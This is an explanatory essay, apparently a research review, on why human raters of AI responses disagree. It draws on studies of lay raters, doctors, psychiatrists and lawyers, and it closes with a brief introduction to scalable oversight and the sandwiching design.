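A record of what raters read can show whether they had a chance to notice a fact. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of chatbot responses and had 300 raters, three per pair, reveal it with the mouse as they read. Raters often decided before reaching the end, and skipped an average of 21.7 words in the response they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose. If the dosage error were in A's last line, some raters would never see it.

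Raters who agreed also read differently from raters who didn't. Those who agreed were more likely to return to a passage. Those who disagreed were more likely to go back and forth between the two responses, and they read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. Both groups read almost the same share of the words. Slow reading and going back and forth may be signs of indecision, but they could also mean that the pair was hard to judge.

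These records are most useful alongside the information test. A nurse who never uncovered the line with the wrong dose probably chose A because they hadn't read it, whatever they know about medicine. If they uncovered it, the record can't show whether they understood the line or how much it mattered to them.

### When agreement is misleading

People can change their answers after a discussion without learning anything. They may defer to someone who seems important, get tired of arguing or believe a persuasive but false claim. According to *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), research on whether social influence makes human crowds wiser has produced mixed results.

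Schaekermann and colleagues took several precautions against conformity, and they interpret their results as evidence that these worked. When two workers disagreed with a third, the group adopted the majority's original label about half the time. But the lone dissenter still gave way in those cases, and the sarcasm task had no answer key to show whether they should have. The workers also had a reason to agree, because they could earn an extra 50 cents, about five minutes' pay, if everyone in the group voted for the expert answer. The researchers eventually paid this bonus to every group that agreed on one of the two labels.

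Developers can sometimes recognise fatigue from which labels raters confuse. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), raters labelled the sentiment of political texts in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. They confused "negative" with "neutral" throughout the project, because indirect criticism often falls between the two. In the later batches, they confused all the labels more often, which the researchers attribute to a breakdown in the labelling process, including raters labelling inattentively. A developer who sees confusion spread across all the labels should be wary of agreements reached in the same period, since tired raters may concede to finish sooner.

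Groups can also agree on wording without resolving their disagreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes evaluations with more than 5,700 participants in which people often preferred group statements written by AI to those written by human mediators, and groups became less polarised. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) objects that a high rating shows only that the AI found wording acceptable to people with different views. The nurse and the third rater might both endorse a statement that answers should be "accurate and kind" and still choose different answers.

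### When continued disagreement is misleading

Raters who still disagree after a discussion may have different values, but they may also be stubborn or not believe what they hear. The group may also lack the relevant knowledge. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, reports that disagreement about hate speech can reach 71% in conflict zones, and argues that only discussion among local experts can resolve it. Outsiders could discuss a harmless-looking phrase at length without learning that it is a threat.

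Sometimes a disagreement depends on a fact that nobody knows. Suppose the third rater prefers reassurance because they think frightened patients stop taking their medicine, while the nurse thinks patients cope well with a blunt answer. Their disagreement looks like a difference in values, and they may describe it that way, but a study of what patients do could resolve it. Asking each rater what evidence would change their mind can help identify such cases. If the third rater would still choose A after learning that fear doesn't affect whether patients take their medicine, a difference in values becomes more likely.

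### Safeguards

A developer can reduce these problems by combining precautions from several of the studies. For the dosage example, the test could work like this:

1. Each rater chooses an answer, scores both for accuracy and reassurance, and writes down a reason before seeing anyone else's. They also state the medicine's maximum daily dose.
2. A random half of the raters receive a neutral note that gives the maximum dose and the dose in each answer. It doesn't call A dangerous, because that would tell raters which answer to choose. The other half receive a note on an irrelevant subject.
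3. Everyone answers again in private, with the option of saying that the case can't be settled. Their pay doesn't depend on agreement.
4. Raters state the maximum dose again, to check that they read and believed the note.

If raters discuss the answers instead of reading a note, several separate groups should consider the same case, so that one forceful person can't decide the result. The developer should also include items with known answers. The most useful are those that most raters initially get wrong, since conformity and good reasoning then lead to different answers. If groups agree on the wrong answer to these items after discussion, their agreement on other items is only weak evidence that they corrected a mistake.

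For raters who received the neutral note, the likely explanations are:

| Knew the dose before | Knew it after | First and second choice | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | A, then B | Competence gap |
| No | Yes | A both times | Competence gap, and accuracy matters less to this rater |
| No | No | A both times | The rater didn't read or believe the note |
| Yes | Yes | A, then B | The rater first overlooked the error, or changed their answer at random |
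| Yes | Yes | A both times | Different values, or a different interpretation of the question |

The control group shows how many raters would have switched anyway. For the last row, the accuracy scores help rule out the possibility that a rater knew the right dose but didn't notice the wrong one in A.

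## What do doctors' disagreements show?

Developers often ask doctors to check medical answers, because lay raters miss errors such as a wrong dose. But doctors also disagree with one another, on tasks ranging from finding a tiny bleed in a photograph to deciding what a chatbot should say to a suicidal user. Expertise settles these disputes best when one doctor can point to something the others can then see. It helps less when a case leaves out a fact the answer depends on. Expertise can't determine what a chatbot ought to do for a patient, although a written rule can get doctors to give the same label.

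### Finding disease in a photograph

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye, and it can lead to blindness. Doctors grade it from photographs as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) compared several ways of choosing the grade for 1,813 photographs. Three retina specialists each graded every photograph alone, then reviewed the disputed ones together until they agreed, a procedure called adjudication. Three other ophthalmologists graded the same photographs without discussion. The researchers used the adjudicated grade as the reference standard, the label they treated as correct.

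| Grader | Moderate or worse cases found | Weighted kappa with the adjudicated grade |
|---|---|---|
| Individual ophthalmologists | 75–76% | 0.80–0.84 |
| Majority of the three ophthalmologists | 84% | 0.87 |
| Individual retina specialists | 74–82% | 0.80–0.91 |
| Majority of the three specialists | 88% | 0.91 |

By majority vote, the specialists missed 25 of the 210 photographs with moderate or worse disease (11.9%), grading 22 of those as healthy. They also graded 58 of the 125 mild cases as healthy. False alarms were rare, so most mistakes were oversights by at least two of the three specialists. Working alone, two of the specialists found no more of the moderate or worse cases than the ophthalmologists did. Much of the benefit seems to have come from looking again after a colleague had noticed something.

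One specialist then reviewed the 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the adjudicated grade. The most common cause was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, which accounted for 69 cases. Another 39 cases involved artefacts, such as dust on the lens that looked like disease, and in 30 the doctors had confused a microaneurysm with a haemorrhage. These are clearly gaps in skill, since the evidence was in the photograph.

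The specialists also found that they had been using different definitions. When checking for swelling near the centre of the retina, some counted fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre, while the protocol counted only those within one. The official scale left it unclear whether an eye with many haemorrhages should be graded moderate or severe. They resolved many of these disputes by agreeing on more precise definitions. This was easier because they all wanted to apply the same scale, and nobody had to give up a view about how to treat patients.

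The reference standard came from the same three specialists, so it records what they could agree on, not what later happened to the patients' sight. A different panel might have agreed on something else. Ali, Basham and colleagues (2019), in *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, checked this by having five panels of three specialists adjudicate the same 499 images. One panel met in person, and the other four reviewed disputed images remotely, taking turns until they agreed. The remote panels' agreement with the in-person panel, measured by weighted kappa, was between 0.921 and 0.963. Two of the remote panels used a form that listed individual features of the disease, and they reached agreement in fewer rounds. The agreed grades are unlikely to depend on one forceful person in the room, though specialists with similar training could still share a mistake.

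Krause and colleagues also trained a grading algorithm on more than 1.6 million images with ordinary labels, and used 3,737 adjudicated images only to choose settings such as image resolution. The algorithm scored 0.986 for detecting moderate or worse disease, compared with 0.942 for an earlier model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But it also had more training data, sharper images and a different design, so the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from adjudication.

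The adjudicated labels had a clearer benefit in testing. When the researchers used sharper images to detect mild or worse disease, the algorithm's score rose from 0.952 to 0.984 against the adjudicated grades, but only slightly against the specialists' majority vote. At the lower resolution, a microaneurysm may fill one pixel or less. The difference is probably because an algorithm that learns to detect microaneurysms is marked wrong whenever the majority overlooked them. A developer who tested only against majority labels might have rejected a real improvement.

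### Correct answers and difficult questions

Doctors can agree more on one question about a case than on another. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten doctors judged AI answers to 200 exam-style questions, with a reference answer on the screen. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.598 for whether an answer was correct. The same doctors rated each question as easy, medium or hard, and for these ratings alpha was only 0.208. The doctors could check each answer against the reference, but they had nothing on the screen to check difficulty against. Difficulty probably depends on what each doctor already knows, so a neurologist and a paediatrician could give different ratings without either being wrong.

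The doctors could abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. The median doctor abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Abstaining lets raters report that they lack the skill to judge, where a forced choice would record a vote anyway. This works only if raters recognise their limits, which the lay rater in the dosage example did not.

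For another 3,600 questions, two doctors judged each answer, and a third voted if the first two had not produced a majority. The third vote resolved 91.6% of those cases. But a third vote always breaks a tie between two options, so this doesn't show that the doctors would have agreed if they had compared their reasons, as the retina specialists did.

Agreement also varied by question in *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), where five experts scored clinical recommendations. The ICCs were 0.940 for the Western diagnosis, 0.901 for the dosage and 0.748 for how to take the medicine. These figures describe the average of five experts' scores, which is always more reliable than one expert's. The standard conversion for k raters is

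single-rater ICC = average ICC / (k − (k − 1) × average ICC)

With five raters, the three figures become 0.76, 0.65 and 0.37. A developer who plans to hire one expert per answer should use these lower numbers.

### Intensive care

In intensive care, a patient's survival offers a partial check on a doctor's judgment. Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, used ratings from 11 consultants at a Glasgow hospital. Each had rated the same 60 cases from A (stable) to E (severely unstable), based on six measurements such as heart rate and drug doses. The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings and ran all 11 on 2,600 cases from another dataset. Half of these patients left intensive care alive within the hour, and half died.

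The models' average pairwise kappa was 0.255, so the advice a hospital received would depend heavily on whose ratings the model learned from. The models agreed less on patients about to be discharged alive (0.174) than on those about to die (0.267). Consultants may differ in how much risk of relapse they accept before calling a patient stable, but the researchers didn't ask them. Models trained on only 60 cases also make mistakes of their own, so 0.255 doesn't measure how much the consultants themselves would disagree.

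Taking a majority vote of all 11 consultants didn't help much. A model trained on the majority labels had an F1 score of 0.254, on a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. The score rose to 0.438 when the vote included only consultants whose ratings a model could reproduce well. The researchers suggest that these consultants apply their own rules consistently. But a consultant who gave nearly every patient the same grade would also be easy to reproduce, while one who considered subtle combinations of measurements would not. The improvement also nearly disappeared in a second test, which used five hours of measurements and more lenient cut-offs.

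Consistent consultants could still disagree with one another. One of the most consistent put 10% of the training cases in the worst category and 3.3% in the middle one, while another put 1.7% in the worst and 36.7% in the middle. Agreement between their two models was low, with a kappa of only 0.27. Survival only partly shows who was right, because a stable patient may stay in intensive care for longer than an hour.

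### Judging a chatbot's medical advice

The largest body of evidence on doctors as raters comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical advice from chatbots. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 doctors, each on whether a response met one written criterion. The doctors disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 response-criterion pairs.

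The researchers first split the variance in the yes-or-no labels into three parts. Differences between doctors, such as some being stricter than others, accounted for 2.4%. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, since some are easier to meet. The remaining 81.8% was residual variance, which neither set of differences explained. The low share for doctors suggests that identifying unusually strict or lenient raters would do little to reduce disagreement. When the researchers removed the votes of seven outliers, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

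Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the residual as doctors' differing reactions to particular cases, plus each doctor's inconsistency. But their model has no term for the case, so the residual also includes real differences in quality between responses. If every doctor agreed on every case and half of the responses met each criterion, the residual would still account for 100% of the variance.

The published figures allow a rough correction. Two doctors who judge the same case disagree about 22% of the time. For yes-or-no labels, the variance within a case is half of that, or 0.11, out of a total variance of 0.181. Subtracting 0.004 for differences in doctors' general strictness leaves 0.106, so disagreement specific to the case, including noise, makes up about 59% of the total. The other 23 points of the 81.8% come from differences between cases that doctors agree about.

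We don't know how much of that 59% is noise, because no doctor judged the same case twice. Evidence from pathology suggests it could be a lot. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists' diagnoses of breast biopsies had 75.3% concordance overall, but only 48% for atypia, a borderline category of abnormal cells. When pathologists looked at atypia slides a second time, they repeated their own diagnosis just 53% of the time. Also, 94.1% of HealthBench's cases have exactly two raters, so most disputes are one against one and can't show whether either doctor's view is unusual.

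To test whether values played a part, the researchers had three language models classify the requirements in each criterion as factual, procedural or normative (value-laden). Doctors disagreed more on criteria with more normative wording, but the effect was small. Wording, criterion length and response length together explained about 1.2% of the variation in whether doctors disagreed. This is weak evidence against a role for values, because the language models disagreed about which requirements were normative, with one choosing 91% of them and another 71%. A criterion can also sound factual and still call for a value judgment. Two doctors might know the same facts about a medicine but differ over how much risk a "safe" dose may carry.

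Missing information had a larger effect. In a separate exercise, doctors had agreed on labels for the kind of uncertainty in each user's question, which Borgohain and Mariathas compared with the disagreement rates for 8,526 cases:

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Disputed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (baseline) |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
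| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

An odds ratio of 2.55 means the odds of a dispute were about two and a half times as high as when the question contained no uncertainty. Doctors who don't know enough about a patient may make different assumptions. In the dosage example, one nurse might assume the patient is a healthy adult, and another might worry about kidney disease. They could know the same dosing rules and still disagree about whether an answer is safe, until someone tells them about the patient's kidneys.

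Real medical uncertainty made almost no difference, perhaps because doctors can agree that the evidence is unsettled and that a good response should acknowledge this. The contrast with incomplete questions is useful, but it may have other causes. The researchers didn't adjust for the criterion, and the criteria used for incomplete questions may have been harder to apply.

The uncertainty labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, which Borgohain and Mariathas take as a sign that most of it has other sources. But this figure would be low even if missing information were the only cause that mattered. If missing information raised the probability of a dispute from 13% to 28% and nothing else had any effect, which cases ended in a dispute would still be largely down to chance. The labels would then explain about 3% of the variance, close to the observed 3.4%.

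### Three psychiatrists

Judgments about mental health are the hardest to check. The three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues scored 360 chatbot responses from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, after a 90-minute practice session with the rating scales. Their highest single-rater ICC was 0.295, below the lowest converted figure for the experts in Chinese medicine, 0.37.

The psychiatrists disagreed about nearly everything, but most about responses on hallucinations, suicide and self-harm, which were the most dangerous subjects. On average, a psychiatrist's score differed from the mean score for the same response by 0.60 points for suicide and 0.46 points for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). This 0.14-point difference is probably not due to chance, but it is small on a five-point scale.

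Their average scores also differed:

| Quality | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Severity of potential harm (5 = no harm) | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |

In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different clinical philosophies. A asked first whether a response could hurt someone, and mostly passed those that couldn't. B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help. C stressed cultural context and gave high marks for boundaries only when the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, whereas A was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be a therapist. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects principled differences that more training or discussion wouldn't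 remove.

The scores fit this explanation in part. C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for boundaries, as a strict rule about disclaimers would produce. But a difference in leniency can also make agreement statistics very low. If one rater gave every response a 4 and another gave every response a 2, alpha would be about −1, even though their scores never moved in opposite directions. Jafari and colleagues interpret the alpha of −0.203 for boundaries as a sign that when one rater scored high, the others scored low, but it could instead reflect a constant gap between raters. They report only the ICC for absolute agreement, not the ICC for consistency, which would ignore such gaps.

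Leniency can't explain all the differences, because C was the strictest about empathy and boundaries but gave the highest scores for harm. Jafari and colleagues take these high scores to mean that C saw more danger in the responses, and present this as part of a coherent philosophy. But their rubric defines 5 as no foreseeable harm. Either C thought the responses were safer than the others did, which weakens their account, or C read the scale backwards, which would be a misunderstanding.

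The rubric may have caused some of the dispute about boundaries too. A score of 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role, while a score of 2 is for a response that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. A response that lacks a disclaimer but doesn't overstep has no obvious place on the scale. C may have applied the words about disclaimers literally, while A may have judged the response as a whole. A clearer rubric could bring their scores together, though they might still disagree about whether a chatbot should give disclaimers.

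Some of what the psychiatrists called a philosophy also depends on facts. B worried that a safe but cold response would make people close the chat and not try again, which researchers could test. Such evidence is hard to collect for mental health, where "there's no blood test for a good response," as B put it, and a response's effects may take years to appear. B also pointed out that raters have to imagine the person who receives the response, and may imagine different people. The same lack of information divided the doctors in HealthBench, and a fuller description of the user could reduce it.

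The study had only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, so it can't separate a clinical philosophy from one person's habits. They also differed in specialty and had between 4 and 13 years of experience. They explained their reasoning after finishing the ratings, so they may have described principles that didn't guide each score. A stronger test would have many psychiatrists state their approach before rating, then check whether those with the same approach give similar scores. The study is convincing evidence that averaging three experts' ratings can hide large differences, but weaker evidence that these differences come from values. The researchers also argued against adjudication without trying it.

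### What a detailed form can settle

Clinicians have agreed much more closely on a similar task. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), psychologists, counsellors and family therapists assessed how chatbots handled 90 simulated conversations, most of them with users at some risk of suicide. Three of the six clinicians rated each conversation, and the overall alpha for agreement was 0.77.

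The six clinicians used a form with 30 specific items rather than general scales. One item, for example, was whether the chatbot had asked a clear question about suicidal thoughts. They also received training, and feedback after every 30 conversations. They still disagreed about a quarter of the time. In the most common type of disagreement, one clinician rated the chatbot's behaviour as best practice and another rated it as potentially very harmful. All six worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, so they may have had more similar views than clinicians chosen at random.

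The two studies differ in too many ways to show how much of the improvement came from the form. But the form has a rule on the question that divided A and C. Under this rule, a chatbot's failure to remind users that it is an AI is a fault, though one unlikely to cause direct harm. A psychiatrist with A's views could follow the rule and still disagree with it, so the alpha of 0.77 shows only that clinicians can apply the form fairly consistently.

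## What do lawyers' disagreements show?

Lawyers who disagree about what a law means can't check their answers against a later outcome, as doctors sometimes can with a diagnosis. A court can settle the dispute, but its ruling binds the parties whether or not it is the best reading of the law. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a ruling in which the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of the right to a fair trial. The vote was nine to eight, so the official answer would have been the opposite if one judge in the majority had switched sides.

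A binding answer is therefore not the same as a correct one. If a panel of doctors voted that the wrong dose in answer A was safe, the dose would still be wrong. A court's ruling, however, can change what the right answer is, because later judges treat it as part of the law. A lawyer who argued for the losing side the day before the ruling may have had a reasonable view, but would be mistaken to tell a client the day after that the court agreed with it. German exam law allows for reasonable differences of this kind. According to Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, examiners must not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate has argued it consistently and with weighty reasons.

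Many legal questions have only one reasonable answer. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished the core of a legal concept, where its meaning is settled, from the penumbra, where it is uncertain. For example, a ban on vehicles in a park clearly applies to a car but may or may not apply to a bicycle. A lawyer who gets a core case wrong probably lacks knowledge or attention, but two equally good lawyers can disagree about a case in the penumbra.

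### Implicit citations in French courts

French judges often apply an article of the Civil Code without giving its number, so lawyers can't find those passages with a keyword search. Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026), in *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, collected 1,015 pairs, each with a passage from a judgment and an article that the court might have applied. To make the task hard, they kept only pairs in which OpenAI's o3 model had labeled the article as applied.

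Two of the researchers, both trained in French civil law, labelled every pair independently. They agreed on 66.6% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.33. The stricter rater said yes to 50% and the more lenient one to 67%.

| | Lenient rater said yes | Lenient rater said no |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rater said yes | 425 | 83 |
| Strict rater said no | 256 | 251 |

A third researcher then acted as arbiter and ruled on the 339 disputes. The retina specialists, by contrast, had reviewed theirs together until they agreed. The arbiter sided with the strict rater in 73.5% of cases. In 147 disputes (43.4%), the arbiter decided that the passage only stated facts or reported what one side claimed. In 61 (18%), a more specialised set of rules applied instead of the article. The arbiter said no for other reasons in 106 cases and yes in 25.

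The individual disputes seem to have had different causes. One passage closely followed the wording of an article on waiving a time limit, but the court was only reporting a woman's argument. The strict rater said yes, which looks like an oversight that a colleague could have pointed out. Another passage used a Civil Code phrase about written proof in a dispute over consumer credit, which has its own code. Judging that passage requires knowing where the Civil Code stops applying and the other code starts.

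A third passage is closer to Hart's penumbra. The court found no proof that a company had permanently lacked electricity, so the company was not justified in completely refusing to perform its side of a contract. This could be a finding of fact or an application of the rule that only a serious breach justifies such a refusal. Floro and colleagues explain that in borderline cases a court has to examine the facts closely to decide whether a rule applies, so the deciding sentence can read like a statement of fact. They acknowledge that their data can't prove that the disputes reflect real legal ambiguity. The labelling question may also be unclear, since the raters had to decide for themselves what counts as applying an article "implicitly".

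### A different threshold for saying yes

A difference in how much evidence the two raters needed before saying yes can account for at most 173 of their 339 disputes, or 51%. If they had ranked the passages in the same order and differed only in this threshold, the lenient rater would have said yes to every pair the strict rater did, and to some others. But in 83 disputes only the strict rater said yes. Subtracting these from the 256 disputes in which only the lenient rater said yes leaves 173.

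The true share is probably much lower. Suppose each rater forms a normally distributed impression of how strongly a passage applies the article, and says yes when it passes a threshold. The four counts in the table then imply a correlation of about 0.55 between the two raters' impressions. If both had used a threshold midway between their own, they would still have disagreed on about 31% of pairs, instead of 33%. Different thresholds explain why one rater said yes more often, but most of the disputes seem to come from different impressions of the same passages. The labels don't show whether those impressions differed because of error, noise or interpretation. There is little sign that values played a part, because the raters were asked what a court had done, not what it should have done.

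The arbiter's rulings don't show that the strict rater was more skilled either. Someone who said no to every disputed pair would have agreed with the strict rater 75.5% of the time, slightly more than the arbiter's 73.5%. The published figures also imply that the arbiter said yes to 9 of the 83 pairs (11%) that only the strict rater had said yes to, and to 16 of the 256 (6%) that only the lenient rater had. The difference between these shares is small enough that it could be chance. A developer who used the 73.5% as a reliability score would mostly be rewarding strictness, a form of level noise.

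The raters' thresholds mattered little in clear cases. When they labelled 100 more pairs that o3 had rejected, the strict rater said no to all of them and the lenient rater said no to 98.

Floro and colleagues' conclusion that models fail where experts disagree is only partly true. Their best system, which combined four language models, wrongly identified implicit citations in 66 pairs, 45 of which were disputed. Among pairs without an implicit citation, its error rate was 14.3% on disputed pairs and 8.4% on agreed ones. But the system also missed 172 implicit citations, 161 of them on pairs where the experts had agreed. Counting both kinds of error, it was wrong on about 27% of the agreed pairs and 17% of the disputed ones. The figures for disputed pairs also depend on the arbiter, since a more lenient one would have counted some of the 45 false alarms as correct.

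### Marking the facts that decide a case

For *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), Xu, Santosh and colleagues had two specialists in human rights law read the facts of 40 Strasbourg cases. For each article the applicant accused a country of violating, the specialists predicted the outcome and highlighted the words that supported their prediction. Across 76 combinations of case and article, their kappa averaged only 0.24. They also differed in how much text they considered relevant, with one highlighting 485 words on average and the other 373.

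The researchers drew up a taxonomy of possible causes of disagreement. The material may cause disagreement because the law allows several readings, the account of the facts is confusing, or the raters lack context. Raters may also make slips or hold different personal views, and their habits or the case law may change over time. The researchers included no separate category for gaps in skill, and they classed differences in legal training under subjectivity.

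To test these explanations, the researchers chose measurable signs of several causes and compared the specialists' agreement with and without each one:

| Sign | Suspected cause | Mean kappa without it | Mean kappa with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The court's database omits the allegation | Missing context | 0.278 | 0.086 |
| The case concerns Article 6, which has many parts | Missing context | 0.260 | 0.150 |
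| The judges' vote was split | Law allows several readings | 0.218 | 0.344 |
| The court lists it as a key case | Law allows several readings | 0.242 | 0.249 |

Missing context had the clearest link to disagreement, as it did for the doctors in HealthBench. The database tends to omit secondary allegations, and the specialists said they needed to know which allegations were secondary. For Article 6, on fair trials, they also needed to know which part of the article was at issue. Secondary allegations may also have few relevant facts, which could explain some of the drop in kappa, because kappa can be low when one label is rare. Agreement was also lower in cases with longer accounts of the facts.

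The researchers found, unexpectedly, that the specialists agreed more when the judges had split. They suggest that the law may have become settled since the judges voted, but the cases dated from 2019 to 2022, which left little time for this. People can also agree about which facts matter and disagree about what follows from them, as the nurse and the third rater do in the dosage example.

The specialists' predictions could have tested that idea. Xu and colleagues report that the two agreed more about the relevant facts when they predicted different outcomes (0.341) than when they predicted the same one (0.225). However, in their description of the method, the higher figure is for cases where the predictions matched, which would reverse the finding. Whether the specialists were equally familiar with a case made no significant difference.

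### Split votes in Strasbourg

The 2024 study by Xu and colleagues looked at the judges' own votes. The judges split on about 7% of 17,604 decisions about whether a country had violated a particular article. In about 60% of the split votes on seven-judge panels, only one judge dissented.

The researchers measured how divided each split vote was by its entropy, which is 0.41 for a six-to-one vote and 0.68 for four to three. Votes were slightly more divided when the accused country had what they classed as a high reputation with the court (0.51 compared with 0.48). They were also more divided when the applicant belonged to a vulnerable group (0.62 compared with 0.50). The paper gives a p-value of 0.006 for the second difference, but its test statistic of −1.89 corresponds to about 0.06. Votes on key cases were slightly less divided than votes on other cases, and 17-judge panels were no more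 divided than smaller ones. The researchers conclude that social and political context matters more than unclear law. The evidence is weak, because the differences are small and the court may prefer to select key cases on which its judges agreed.

They also trained LegalBERT, a small language model for legal text, to predict violations, and tested whether its confidence reflected the judges' votes. Its predicted probability of a violation differed from the share of judges who found one by an average of 25 percentage points on unanimous votes and 41 points on split votes. A model that always gave a probability of 50% would be 36 points off on a six-to-one vote and closer on more evenly divided ones.

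Training the model on vote shares instead of outcomes barely helped. The gap on split votes was still 41 points. Moving all its probabilities towards 50% reduced that gap to 28 points but raised the gap on unanimous votes to 37. Split cases were harder for the model than unanimous ones, but their difficulty had almost no correlation with how divided the judges were. Standard reward models had a similar problem with disputed pairs in preference data.

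### Lawyers grading AI answers

Several recent studies report how well legal experts agree when they grade AI output, including *GreekBarBench* (2025), *LEXam* (2025) and *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025). Nagl's survey gives an agreement figure for another, Legal Research Bench.

| Source | Raters | What they graded | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GreekBarBench* | Two licensed lawyers | Answers to 87 bar exam questions | Alpha 0.74 |
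| Nagl, on Legal Research Bench | US attorneys | Research answers, against yes-or-no criteria | Kappa 0.64 |
| *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* | Three legally qualified experts | Risk of a lawsuit after simulated mediation | Kappa 0.61 |
| The same study | Three other experts | Satisfaction of the parties | Kappa 0.34 |
| *LEXam* | Three legal experts | 50 answers to law exam questions | Weighted kappa 0.49 |

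The rows use different statistics, so they are only roughly comparable. In *LEXam*, the experts' scores had an average correlation of 0.70, well above their kappa. Correlation ignores constant differences in strictness, so some of their disagreement probably came from differences in leniency. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) reports that splitting answers into separate points raised experts' agreement on correctness by 11%, but did not improve their agreement on relevance.

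Lawyers' rankings can also depend on how they are asked to judge. In a study that Nagl describes, attorneys judged AI answers written at three levels of quality. Their rankings correlated with the intended order at 0.91 when they compared answers in pairs, but at only 0.15 when they scored answers against a rubric. Real answers may be harder to rank, because one can be better on one legal issue and worse on another.

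The clearest evidence that good lawyers can see the same fault and weigh it differently comes from a mock Thai bar exam. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three certified examiners graded the same 15 answers from 0 to 10, using the official regulation and a model answer. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.75 on two of the three questions and −0.34 on the third.

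Most of the disagreement came from three answers. Each reached the right conclusion but left out the section of the law that decided the matter. The regulation gives 0–1 points for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7–8 for one with good reasoning, but doesn't specify how to treat this omission. One examiner gave the answers 1, 1 and 2 points, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. General strictness explains little of this difference, because the same examiner averaged less than a point below the others on the other 12 answers. A gap in skill is also an unlikely explanation, since the researchers report that all three examiners noticed the omission. The examiners may have interpreted "good reasoning" differently or differed in how much they cared about citing the right law.

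Akarajaradwong and colleagues also had 26 language models grade the answers. On the three disputed ones, 22 models scored close to the majority and none consistently matched the strict examiner. A developer who chose an AI judge for its agreement with the panel would have excluded the strict examiner's reading, although nobody had shown that reading to be wrong.

### Rulings as test questions

A ruling can still help to identify a competence gap. A developer could ask raters what the court decided and, separately, whether they think the decision was right. A rater who gets the first question wrong lacks knowledge, like the lay rater who doesn't know the maximum dose. Raters who describe the decision correctly but disagree with it don't have this gap, and the eight judges on the losing side of the fair-trial case would presumably be among them.

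Asking raters to predict a ruling is a weaker test of skill in borderline cases. Someone who predicted the losing side of a nine-to-eight vote agreed with eight experienced judges, so the mistake is weak evidence that they lack skill. Repeated wrong predictions in unanimous cases would be stronger evidence.

Carelessness is also unlikely to explain most dissents. Xu and colleagues found no documented evidence of careless judging at the Strasbourg court. A reliability parameter based on agreement would still be low for a judge who often dissented.

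We can't tell from votes alone whether judges disagree about interpretation or values. One judge might find a violation because they read "fair trial" broadly, and another because they care more about protecting defendants from the state. Judges' backgrounds can matter too. Studies cited by Xu and colleagues found that judges from the accused country dissent more often when the court finds a violation. A written dissent gives the judge's legal reasons but may not show which values made one reading more persuasive than another.

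## Can AI assistance close the gap between lay raters and experts?

A developer can't hire a nurse or a lawyer for every comparison. An AI assistant might instead show lay raters what an expert would notice, such as a wrong dose in one of the answers. Ideally, this would change what raters see without changing their priorities. In several experiments, AI assistance has made people more accurate on factual questions, though not always as accurate as the AI itself. These experiments didn't test whether it also changed what people cared about.

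### Sandwiching

Scalable oversight is the name for methods meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they couldn't judge well unaided. To test such a method, researchers need tasks that the supervisors can't do but someone else can. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a design called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable than the people supervising it but less capable than experts. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe how it works:

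1. Researchers choose a task on which a model knows more than most people but less than experts.
2. Non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model, without help from experts or anything experts have written.
3. Experts judge the results at the end, which tells the researchers how well the method worked.

In Cotra's example, people with no clinical training try to make a language model give only appropriate medical advice, without asking a clinician or reading the medical literature.

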